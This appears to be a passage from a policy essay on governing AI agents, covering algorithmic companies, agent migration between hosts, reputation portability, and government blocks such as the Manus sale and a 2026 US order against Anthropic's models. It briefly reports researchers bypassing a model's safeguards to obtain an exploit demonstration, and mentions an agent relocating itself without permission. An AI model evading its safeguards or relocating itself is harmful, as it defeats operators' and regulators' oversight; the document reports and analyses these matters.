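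An owner could probably register an A-corp wherever the law is weakest, since owners of ordinary companies can already do so. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2021) starts from Shawn Bayern's 2014 demonstration that anyone can put an algorithm in control of an American limited liability company. LoPucki argues that such companies could easily change their legal home, that governments compete for company registrations, and that officials often can't tell who controls a company. Strict rules in one jurisdiction would therefore have little effect.

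Argentina may provide the first test. In May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies", as part of a reform that also reduces state intervention in how companies organise themselves (Perfil, *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos*, 2026). One aim is to attract foreign businesses (The News International, *Argentina to become world's first country to introduce 'AI-Automated' company*, 2026). In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib welcome the idea but complain that the bill requires little more than the word "Automatizada" in the company's name. The bill makes the company pay for harm its agents cause but creates no keys or ownership disclosure to help a victim identify the company.

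The bill was still before Congress in late September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) warned of a "laboratory of artificial impunity". That seems somewhat too strong, since Stanciuc describes a human promoter with unlimited liability. But the restaurants would recover little from a promoter with no money, and they would still have to identify the company first.

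D could deal only with A-corps whose registers disclose who owns them. This would be harder inside the EU. If one member state created a lax form of A-corp, the *Centros* judgment suggests that the others might have to let those A-corps open branches, at least until the EU agreed on common rules.

Like other companies, an A-corp would have a weaker claim than a person to choose its regime. In 1984 the publisher of the *Daily Mail* asked Britain for consent to move its central management to the Netherlands, mainly to save tax, while remaining a British company. The European Court of Justice held in 1988 that companies exist only through the national law that creates them, and that Britain could require consent for such a move. Later judgments have given companies more freedom to move within the EU. Still, a government that creates a new kind of company can attach conditions to it, including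 a duty to settle open cases before leaving. That duty would also have to apply when the agent is transferred to another company.

*How to Count AIs* defends the A-corp purely as a practical way to assign liability and doesn't rely on AI systems being conscious. Showing that an agent has a claim for its own sake would need a different argument. If an agent relocated itself without its operator's permission, that would be a security failure to contain and report, whatever the agent's legal status.

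### What travels with the agent

When the firm moves its agent to new servers, it also has to decide what counts as the same agent. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define an agent as its identity, memory and "body" (its code, instructions, tools and policies). They treat the underlying model, the software that runs it and the computer as replaceable. On this definition, the firm can replace one company's model with another's and still have the same purchasing agent.

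Their procedure for a move has six steps. The old copy stops taking new work, and the system locks it so that it can't act. The system then records the agent's memory, unfinished tasks and exact software version. It checks that the record is intact and that the new host can do what the tasks require. Next it connects the agent to the new host's services and passwords, and loads the memory. The new copy starts work only after final checks. The old one stays locked because, if both could place orders, the restaurants might get their cooking oil twice.

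Zhao and Zhao also have a rule for differences between hosts: "Capability loss should fail closed", while new capabilities need authorisation. Suppose that in B the agent could check suppliers' food-safety certificates in a database that the host in E can't access. The agent then stops buying food until somebody restores the check. If the host in E also offers a credit line, the agent can't use it until someone with authority approves it. This is a good rule for regime changes too, because it stops a safeguard from disappearing when nobody sets it up again.

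Applied to the purchasing agent, a move from B to E might look like this.

| Item | What happens at the move |
|---|---|
| Permanent number and link to the firm | Travel unchanged |
| Restaurants' order histories | Travel if the restaurants agree |
| Passwords and payment keys | B's stop working, and the agent gets new ones in E |
| Spending limits and approval rules | Travel, and only an authorised person can loosen them |
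| Logs | A sealed copy stays in B, and E can see the incidents |

The software exists, but the tests were small. In one, an agent moved between a laptop and a desktop, then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and then from one chat service to another. It kept its identity, its memory and the numbers of 22 past tasks. In another, five supervised round trips between two systems all succeeded at the first attempt, but the tasks were simple sums. The researchers also deliberately interrupted one task, and the agent finished it without repeating the earlier work. They tested the rule on lost capabilities only in a scripted check, not in a live move. In that check, the software refused a task because the new host lacked a required safeguard.

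The lock works only if the people running the agent respect it, and Zhao and Zhao exclude copies that have their own working passwords. If the firm secretly keeps such a copy running in B, somebody outside the firm has to cancel the copy's passwords.

An agent that made 50,000 good purchases with one model may do badly after the firm replaces that model, so its good record should state which model it used. But if replacing the model also erased the bad record, the firm could escape its agent's history by changing a setting. After a major change, it seems best to stop relying on earlier evidence that the agent works well but still hold the firm responsible for past harm.

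### Why a platform might make leaving easier

An honest developer's record is an asset, and losing it can be the main deterrent to leaving a platform. Suppose a developer sells its agent through a marketplace and spends two years connecting the agent to suppliers and building a history of completed orders. The marketplace then raises its commission. The developer can take its code elsewhere but not its history, so it has to pay the higher rate. If it expects this problem, which economists call hold-up, it will invest less from the start.

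Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, models a right to take part of that history to another platform. In the model, the marketplace can raise its fees until the developer is just willing to stay, so the developer earns only what it could earn by leaving. Let *p* be the share of the record it can take, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything it may lawfully export. With Xie's illustrative numbers, each developer invests

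(0.8 + 2*p*)/4

That is 0.20 with no portability, 0.41 when *p* is 0.42, and 0.70 with full portability. Developers invest more even if none ever leaves, because the threat of leaving protects their earnings.

The marketplace may also gain, since one agent can make others more useful. A reliable payment agent, for example, lets purchasing agents complete orders they could previously only recommend. Without such benefits, the marketplace in Xie's example would stay closed, because a first small step towards portability would add value at a rate of about 1.6 but leave an extra 2.4 with developers. In general, no portability is best for the marketplace if developers would hardly invest more, if they can already take most of what matters, or if rivals would gain too much. Full portability is best if agents depend heavily on one another and transfers are cheap and safe. Between these cases, the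 marketplace does best by letting part of the record travel. In Xie's baseline, that part is 42% when the evidence in the records is fairly reliable.

The level of portability that is best for the marketplace may not be best for society. The marketplace loses when developers keep more money or rivals win customers, but for society these are mostly transfers, so the marketplace will allow too little portability. It may allow too much, however, if moves create security risks or duplicated work for others. That possibility is a reason for regulators not to require full portability everywhere.

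Other platforms also have to accept an agent's record. A marketplace won't pay to export histories that no other platform accepts, or to read histories that none exports, so platforms may do nothing even if they would gain by acting together. An agreement to accept each other's records could solve this.

Xie did not fit this theoretical model to any real platform. The model also leaves out the developer that wants to lose its history. Given a choice, the firm would export its 50,000 good orders and leave out the cooking oil incident. A right to take a record should therefore come with a duty to take all of it, including the incidents. This would help honest developers move and make it harder for dishonest ones to start again.

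### Privacy, forgeries and old mistakes

A permanent number makes it easy to link an agent's transactions. Anyone who can see the orders a restaurant's agent places on several marketplaces could work out what the restaurant buys, what it pays and perhaps how well it is doing. How much is exposed depends on the system's design. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) keeps the user's biometric data on the user's own device but publishes the link between user and agent on a blockchain, where nobody can erase it. That is hard to reconcile with EU privacy law, which gives people a right to have some personal data deleted. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* stresses that linking an identity to an agent doesn't require publishing that identity. A register could hold the owner's name and release it only to a court or to somebody with a plausible claim.

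Friedman and Resnick described a more private option, in which a trusted body gives each person a single pseudonym for each market but cannot tell which pseudonym it gave to whom. Nobody could get a second pseudonym in the same market, so a bad record would stay with a person without revealing their name. This would work less well for companies, because one person can form many of them.

Records can also be false. A digital signature proves who issued a record but not that it is true, and a marketplace in E could sell clean records to newcomers. One owner can run dozens of agents that praise one another. Xie would make forgery less rewarding by replacing the general score with specific claims that each name the task, the version of the agent, the test, the issuer and the date. D could then decide which issuers to believe, and a history of buying office chairs would not help an agent that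 wants to buy food.

Some entries will be honest mistakes. For example, the bad oil may have been the supplier's fault, but a regulator in E that sees only the word "incident" could turn away a careful firm. The firm should be able to see its record, add a reply and appeal to someone other than the marketplace that wrote the entry. Entries under appeal also need to be clearly marked, because a bank supervisor can call a colleague about a confusing file, but a supplier's software probably can't.

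Even correct entries should eventually expire, as most unpaid debts disappear from American credit reports after seven years. But if they expire too soon, a firm can escape its record by waiting, just as it could by taking a new name. For the patient firm with $200,000 of monthly orders, honest business is worth $240,000. If its record cleared after a year without business and all its customers returned, it could steal $140,000, wait and come back, for a total of about $263,000. If the record took two years to clear, the total would be only $207,000, less than honest business is worth. Real customers would remember the theft after the record cleared, so a shorter period might be enough. But the period should include only time when the firm is trading under its own number. Otherwise it could wait out the penalty while running a different agent in E.

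## When a government blocks or forces a move

A permanent record makes leaving less rewarding, but a company can still leave. A government can also forbid the move, or allow it and later undo what the company did abroad. In 2026, China and the United States each used such powers on a prominent AI company, and neither published its reasons at the time.

### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that writes code, does market research and prepares budgets. A Chinese disputes lawyer, writing for Chambers, traces it to engineers at a Beijing company founded in 2022. A related company in Singapore became its official developer, and the agent came out in March 2025. That spring the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. In mid-2025 the company closed its Chinese offices and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore.

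*China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) reports that Manus's move got around both American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. That makes it regime shopping, though neither set of rules had much to do with how safely the agent behaved. Manus was unusually easy to move because it runs on Western companies' models instead of training its own.

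China did not stop Manus from leaving. On 29 December 2025 the company announced that it was joining Meta, in a deal the press valued at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Ten days later China's Ministry of Commerce said it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports, data and investment.

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Manus's leaders could not leave China. According to Chambers, officials had interviewed two executives and advised them to stay for the time being, which the newspaper described as guidance, not a formal ban. The ministry said it knew nothing about the matter. The advice may have affected the executives much as a ban would have, except that they could hardly appeal against it.

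On 27 April, the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for threats to national security prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

### One sentence and no reasons

The published decision is one sentence long. It cites "laws and regulations" without naming any, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The companies could not appeal, because Chinese law bars courts and higher officials from reviewing these decisions.

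Chambers gives a plausible account of the officials' reasoning. China's investment law covers foreigners who invest in China "directly or indirectly", and its review rules cover purchases that give a foreigner control of key technologies. The decision refers to the Manus "project" rather than the Singaporean company, so officials probably saw the agent, its staff and its Beijing origins as one Chinese business with a foreign owner. TechNode (2026) reported on the day of the decision that two affiliated companies in Beijing were still active.

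TechNode also reported that core AI algorithms are restricted exports and that the parties had apparently skipped the licensing procedure. This is doubtful. Chambers points out that the most relevant entry on China's list covers technologies such as speech recognition only if designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. Nobody has shown that Manus's software falls under that entry, and the authorities never publicly found a violation.

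The companies may have learned more in private. A review can have three stages, lasting 15, 30 and 60 business days, and can end in approval with conditions (Zhou, 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). The parties can also change their plans during the review. Chambers therefore suspects that the ban followed failed negotiations, though the decision doesn't show whether any took place.

Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks China worried about losing technology, data and skilled staff to an American rival, and about a company that seemed to be evading Chinese rules. Chambers adds that the decision protects the Chinese AI industry and serves as a warning to other founders. Only the concern about data resembles oversight of what an agent does to people.

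The remedy also suggests that safety was not the aim. China let Manus keep running the same agent and changed only who could own it. Changing the owner would have done little to protect users from a dangerous agent. A defender of the decision could argue that keeping advanced technology from a rival is a safety measure, but that argument would justify blocking almost any sale to an American company.

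### What it took to undo the sale

Meta said the purchase complied with the law, but it did not contest the decision. It earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, which may be part of the reason.

Early investors, including the Chinese internet company Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which would have reversed the relocation as well as the sale. In September, TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the original founders were running Manus as an independent company again. Its ownership is still unclear.

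Some of the disruption fell on users. On 11 August, Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) announced that the company would begin deleting the data that certain users had created since 29 December. The deletion would start on 23 August, and the note cited "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions". Affected users could download their work and restore it afterwards. Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage* (2026) reports that some also had their subscriptions cancelled, with partial refunds.

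If this had happened to the purchasing agent, the restaurants in D would have had 12 days to save almost eight months of orders. That is less than the 60 days' notice suggested earlier for a firm that leaves by choice. A government that orders a separation can set the notice period, and it has less excuse than a struggling firm for making it short.

Even if Manus deletes data and investors return money, Meta's engineers can't unlearn what they saw in the months the two companies spent together. If China wanted to keep the technology at home, it should have objected before the deal closed or when Manus left Beijing.

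A company that leaves China now can't easily tell when it has fully left. Chambers concedes that nobody can say in advance how much connection to China is enough for a ban. The American rule on inversions is crude, but it gives percentages that a company can check before it moves. Founders who want to sell to a foreign buyer may respond by starting abroad. China is also making other routes out harder. The law firm Withers reports that China's securities regulator is pushing companies to list in Hong Kong directly instead of through offshore holding companies. Officials in Beijing might say they meant to deter the next Manus, and that may well work on founders who have already built their product in China.

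### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the company received an order to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

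Accounts differ on who lost access. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone outside the United States. The government has not published the order, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable the models for all its customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud business also said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", so Americans in the United States lost access too.

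According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

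Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it reports that the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. The company's own list of them includes giving officials earlier access to powerful new models.

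Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export control law as the directive's likely legal basis. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company, by private letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese buyers. It had never before used one to keep a commercial AI model from all foreigners.

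The order seems more likely to have been a clumsy security measure than a vendetta, although outsiders can't check this while the letter stays secret. Some people suspected a grudge because the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners. The government also lifted the order on Anthropic soon after the company fixed the reported problem. Unlike the Manus decision, the order at least seems to have concerned something the model could do.

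### Could Anthropic have moved to Austria?

While the order was still in force, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to the European Commission. He urged EU countries to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union" and proposed offering the company capital, market access and legal certainty.

The letter makes an attractive case for free exit. People who think exit disciplines regulators are usually thinking of slow or expensive rules, but exit could also protect a company from a government that acts in secret and gives no reasons. If Anthropic could have left within a week, the Commerce Department would have had a reason to explain itself.

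It is hard to see how Anthropic could have left. It could have opened an office in Vienna, but the order would still have bound the American company that owned the models. To put the models out of the government's reach, Anthropic would have had to send their weights abroad. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. The order already barred a foreign employee from using the models in San Francisco. The government would surely have treated sending the weights to Austria as an export too, so Anthropic would have needed permission from the department it wanted to escape.

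Anthropic could instead have started again in Europe with new models. It would have had to persuade its engineers and investors to come along and find enough computing power, most of which runs on American chips. This would have taken years, while the order lasted 18 days. Anthropic would also still have been under government control, because the Commission can restrict access to a general-purpose model too, though it must act under a published law and its decisions can be appealed in court.

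Leaving a country therefore gives a developer little protection from a sudden order. A company that fears such an order has to spread its staff and computers across several countries beforehand, which is expensive and may also require licences.

Customers can leave much more easily. If the purchasing agent had run on Fable 5, the firm in B would have lost it on a Friday evening, but the firm might have switched to another company's model by Monday. It could have chosen one from a different country, in case the American government issued another order. If enough foreign customers do this, American developers lose money and complain, which puts some pressure on the government even though no developer has moved.

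The Austrian offer also risked sheltering a dangerous model, which its supporters don't mention. When Pröll wrote, the public had heard little beyond Anthropic's side of the story, and the flaw could still have turned out to be serious. A country that wants to protect developers from arbitrary orders would first need to know why an order was made, and the government that issued it may refuse to say.

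### Chips and rented computers

A government can also restrict moves by controlling something developers need wherever they go. The United States does this with advanced chips, most of which American companies design.

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply such chips to any company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, confirmed that the rule applies wherever the company operates, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. It may still get some chips, because since January BIS has considered certain sales to China case by case, including sales of Nvidia's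 H200, according to Baker McKenzie.

Until recently, a Chinese developer could also rent chips it was not allowed to buy, using them over the internet while they stayed in a foreign company's data centre. In November BIS (2026) released a rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, to stop companies from getting around American controls this way. The rule took effect on 19 November.

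Sellers now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in the listed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which many developers have used for training, scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

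Suppose a data centre in Japan wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. That comes to 15.8 million units, so its supplier needs a licence. If it rents out only 500, the total is 7.9 million and this part of the rule doesn't apply. Splitting the 1,000 between two data centres doesn't avoid the rule if they share work over a network, because BIS then counts them together. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

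The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS fears that traders will pass them on. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt. Even a developer with no Chinese connection may therefore find it harder to move its computing to Singapore than it was a few months ago.

This friction falls mainly on large developers. The firm in B rents only a few servers for its purchasing agent, so even if it were Chinese, it would stay far below 760 advanced chips. A Chinese developer that trains its own models now has much less reason to move its computers abroad and more reason to move its headquarters, because the remote-access rule depends on where a company and its parent are based. Manus made roughly the move that the American rules encourage, but the Chinese government then blocked the sale that was supposed to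 pay for it. A Chinese founder may have no move that satisfies both governments.

The November rule also repealed an earlier control on exporting the weights of some advanced models, which the government had said in 2025 it would not enforce. An American developer that plans to take its models abroad still can't be sure what the law will require when it does, because the June order suggests that the Commerce Department can impose a new restriction by letter in an afternoon.

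### Four safeguards

These cases suggest that any government that blocks a move should publish its grounds, set a time limit, let a court review the decision, and address a risk that the agent or its developer actually poses.

Chambers treats the American campaign against TikTok as a mirror image of Manus, since both governments looked past a company's place of registration. The US government feared that China could use TikTok, a video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. A 2024 law required ByteDance to sell its American business or lose access to the market. Congress published a report setting out its reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025.

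| | Published grounds | Time limit | Court review | Tied to a risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus decision | None | None | None | Mostly about who owns the technology |
| Anthropic order | None from the government | None known, though it lasted 18 days | Very limited | Yes, but far broader than the reported flaw |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | Yes | None | Very limited | Partly, since it depends on a customer's headquarters and not its conduct |
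| TikTok law | Yes | Restrictions end after an approved sale | Yes | Yes, data and influence |

The two export controls do badly on court review because the 2018 law exempts most such decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but that case is much harder to win. The chip rule does better on openness because anyone can read it and send BIS comments until 19 January 2027, although it took effect two months before that deadline.

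The fourth safeguard is the hardest to apply, because governments can describe almost anything as a security risk. One useful test is whether the developer could get the ban lifted by changing its agent. If no change would make a difference, the ban is probably not about safety. When Anthropic built a better filter, the order ended. No change to the Manus agent would have saved the sale, because the government objected to the buyer.

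A decision can have all four safeguards and still be unwise. Many people thought the TikTok law was unwise, but they could at least read the government's arguments and answer them.

Suppose A's government learns that the purchasing agent's model can be tricked into breaking into suppliers' computers, and forbids the company in A from transferring the model to E. With these safeguards, the order would describe the type of flaw and put the technical details in a sealed annex for the judge. It would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it with fresh evidence, and it would end once the company had fixed the flaw. The company could then plan with the order in mind, and E's regulator would know what to check if the model were later transferred there.

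### When security can't wait

Security officials may find all this naive. Once a developer has copied a model's weights to a server abroad, no court can bring them back. A public explanation of a flaw can also teach attackers how to use it. If the law promised companies a hearing before any order, some would move while they waited, much as Colonial Bank seems to have left before the OCC could act. Courts are also slow. Nearly five and a half years passed between the first American order to sell TikTok's US business, in August 2020, and the joint venture that replaced it in January 2026. The Commerce Department could point out that it partly reopened access to Anthropic's models within two weeks, a result its spokesman defended (Fortune, 2026).

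Suppose a court needs 14 days to hear a case, and shutting off a model costs its users and developer $10 million a day. Suppose also that if the danger is real and the model stays on, attackers will do $5 billion of damage in those 14 days. Shutting it off at once costs $140 million, which is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real is above 2.8% (140 ÷ 5,000). With these invented numbers, a government can reasonably act before the hearing on quite thin evidence.

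But somebody has to review the ban, because new evidence can show that it costs more than the damage it prevents. If the hearing reveals that weaker models can do the same thing, the chance of extra damage might fall to 1%. Another 14 days of the ban would then cost $140 million to prevent an expected $50 million of damage. The official who issued the order may be reluctant to admit this, and if the evidence stays secret, nobody else can point it out.

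Urgency can therefore justify holding the hearing after the order, but it hardly justifies skipping the hearing. Judges could handle secrecy by examining classified evidence in private, as American judges already do in other cases. Even Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

No such law existed in June. As Just Security points out, a government that won't adopt general safety rules for AI may only be able to send private letters to individual companies when it finds something alarming. An emergency power with a deadline and review by a judge would let officials act faster than they could by passing a new statute, and would protect developers more than a letter does.

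How much delay is acceptable depends on whether the government can still act later. If a developer is about to send weights abroad, officials may have only one chance to stop it. If the developer only offers the model to customers from its own servers, the government can cut off access at any time, though it can't undo an attack that has already happened. The sale of Manus was less urgent than either, because China had allowed the company to leave months earlier and then took four more months to decide. Even if China had secrets to protect, it had time to write a decision longer than one sentence.
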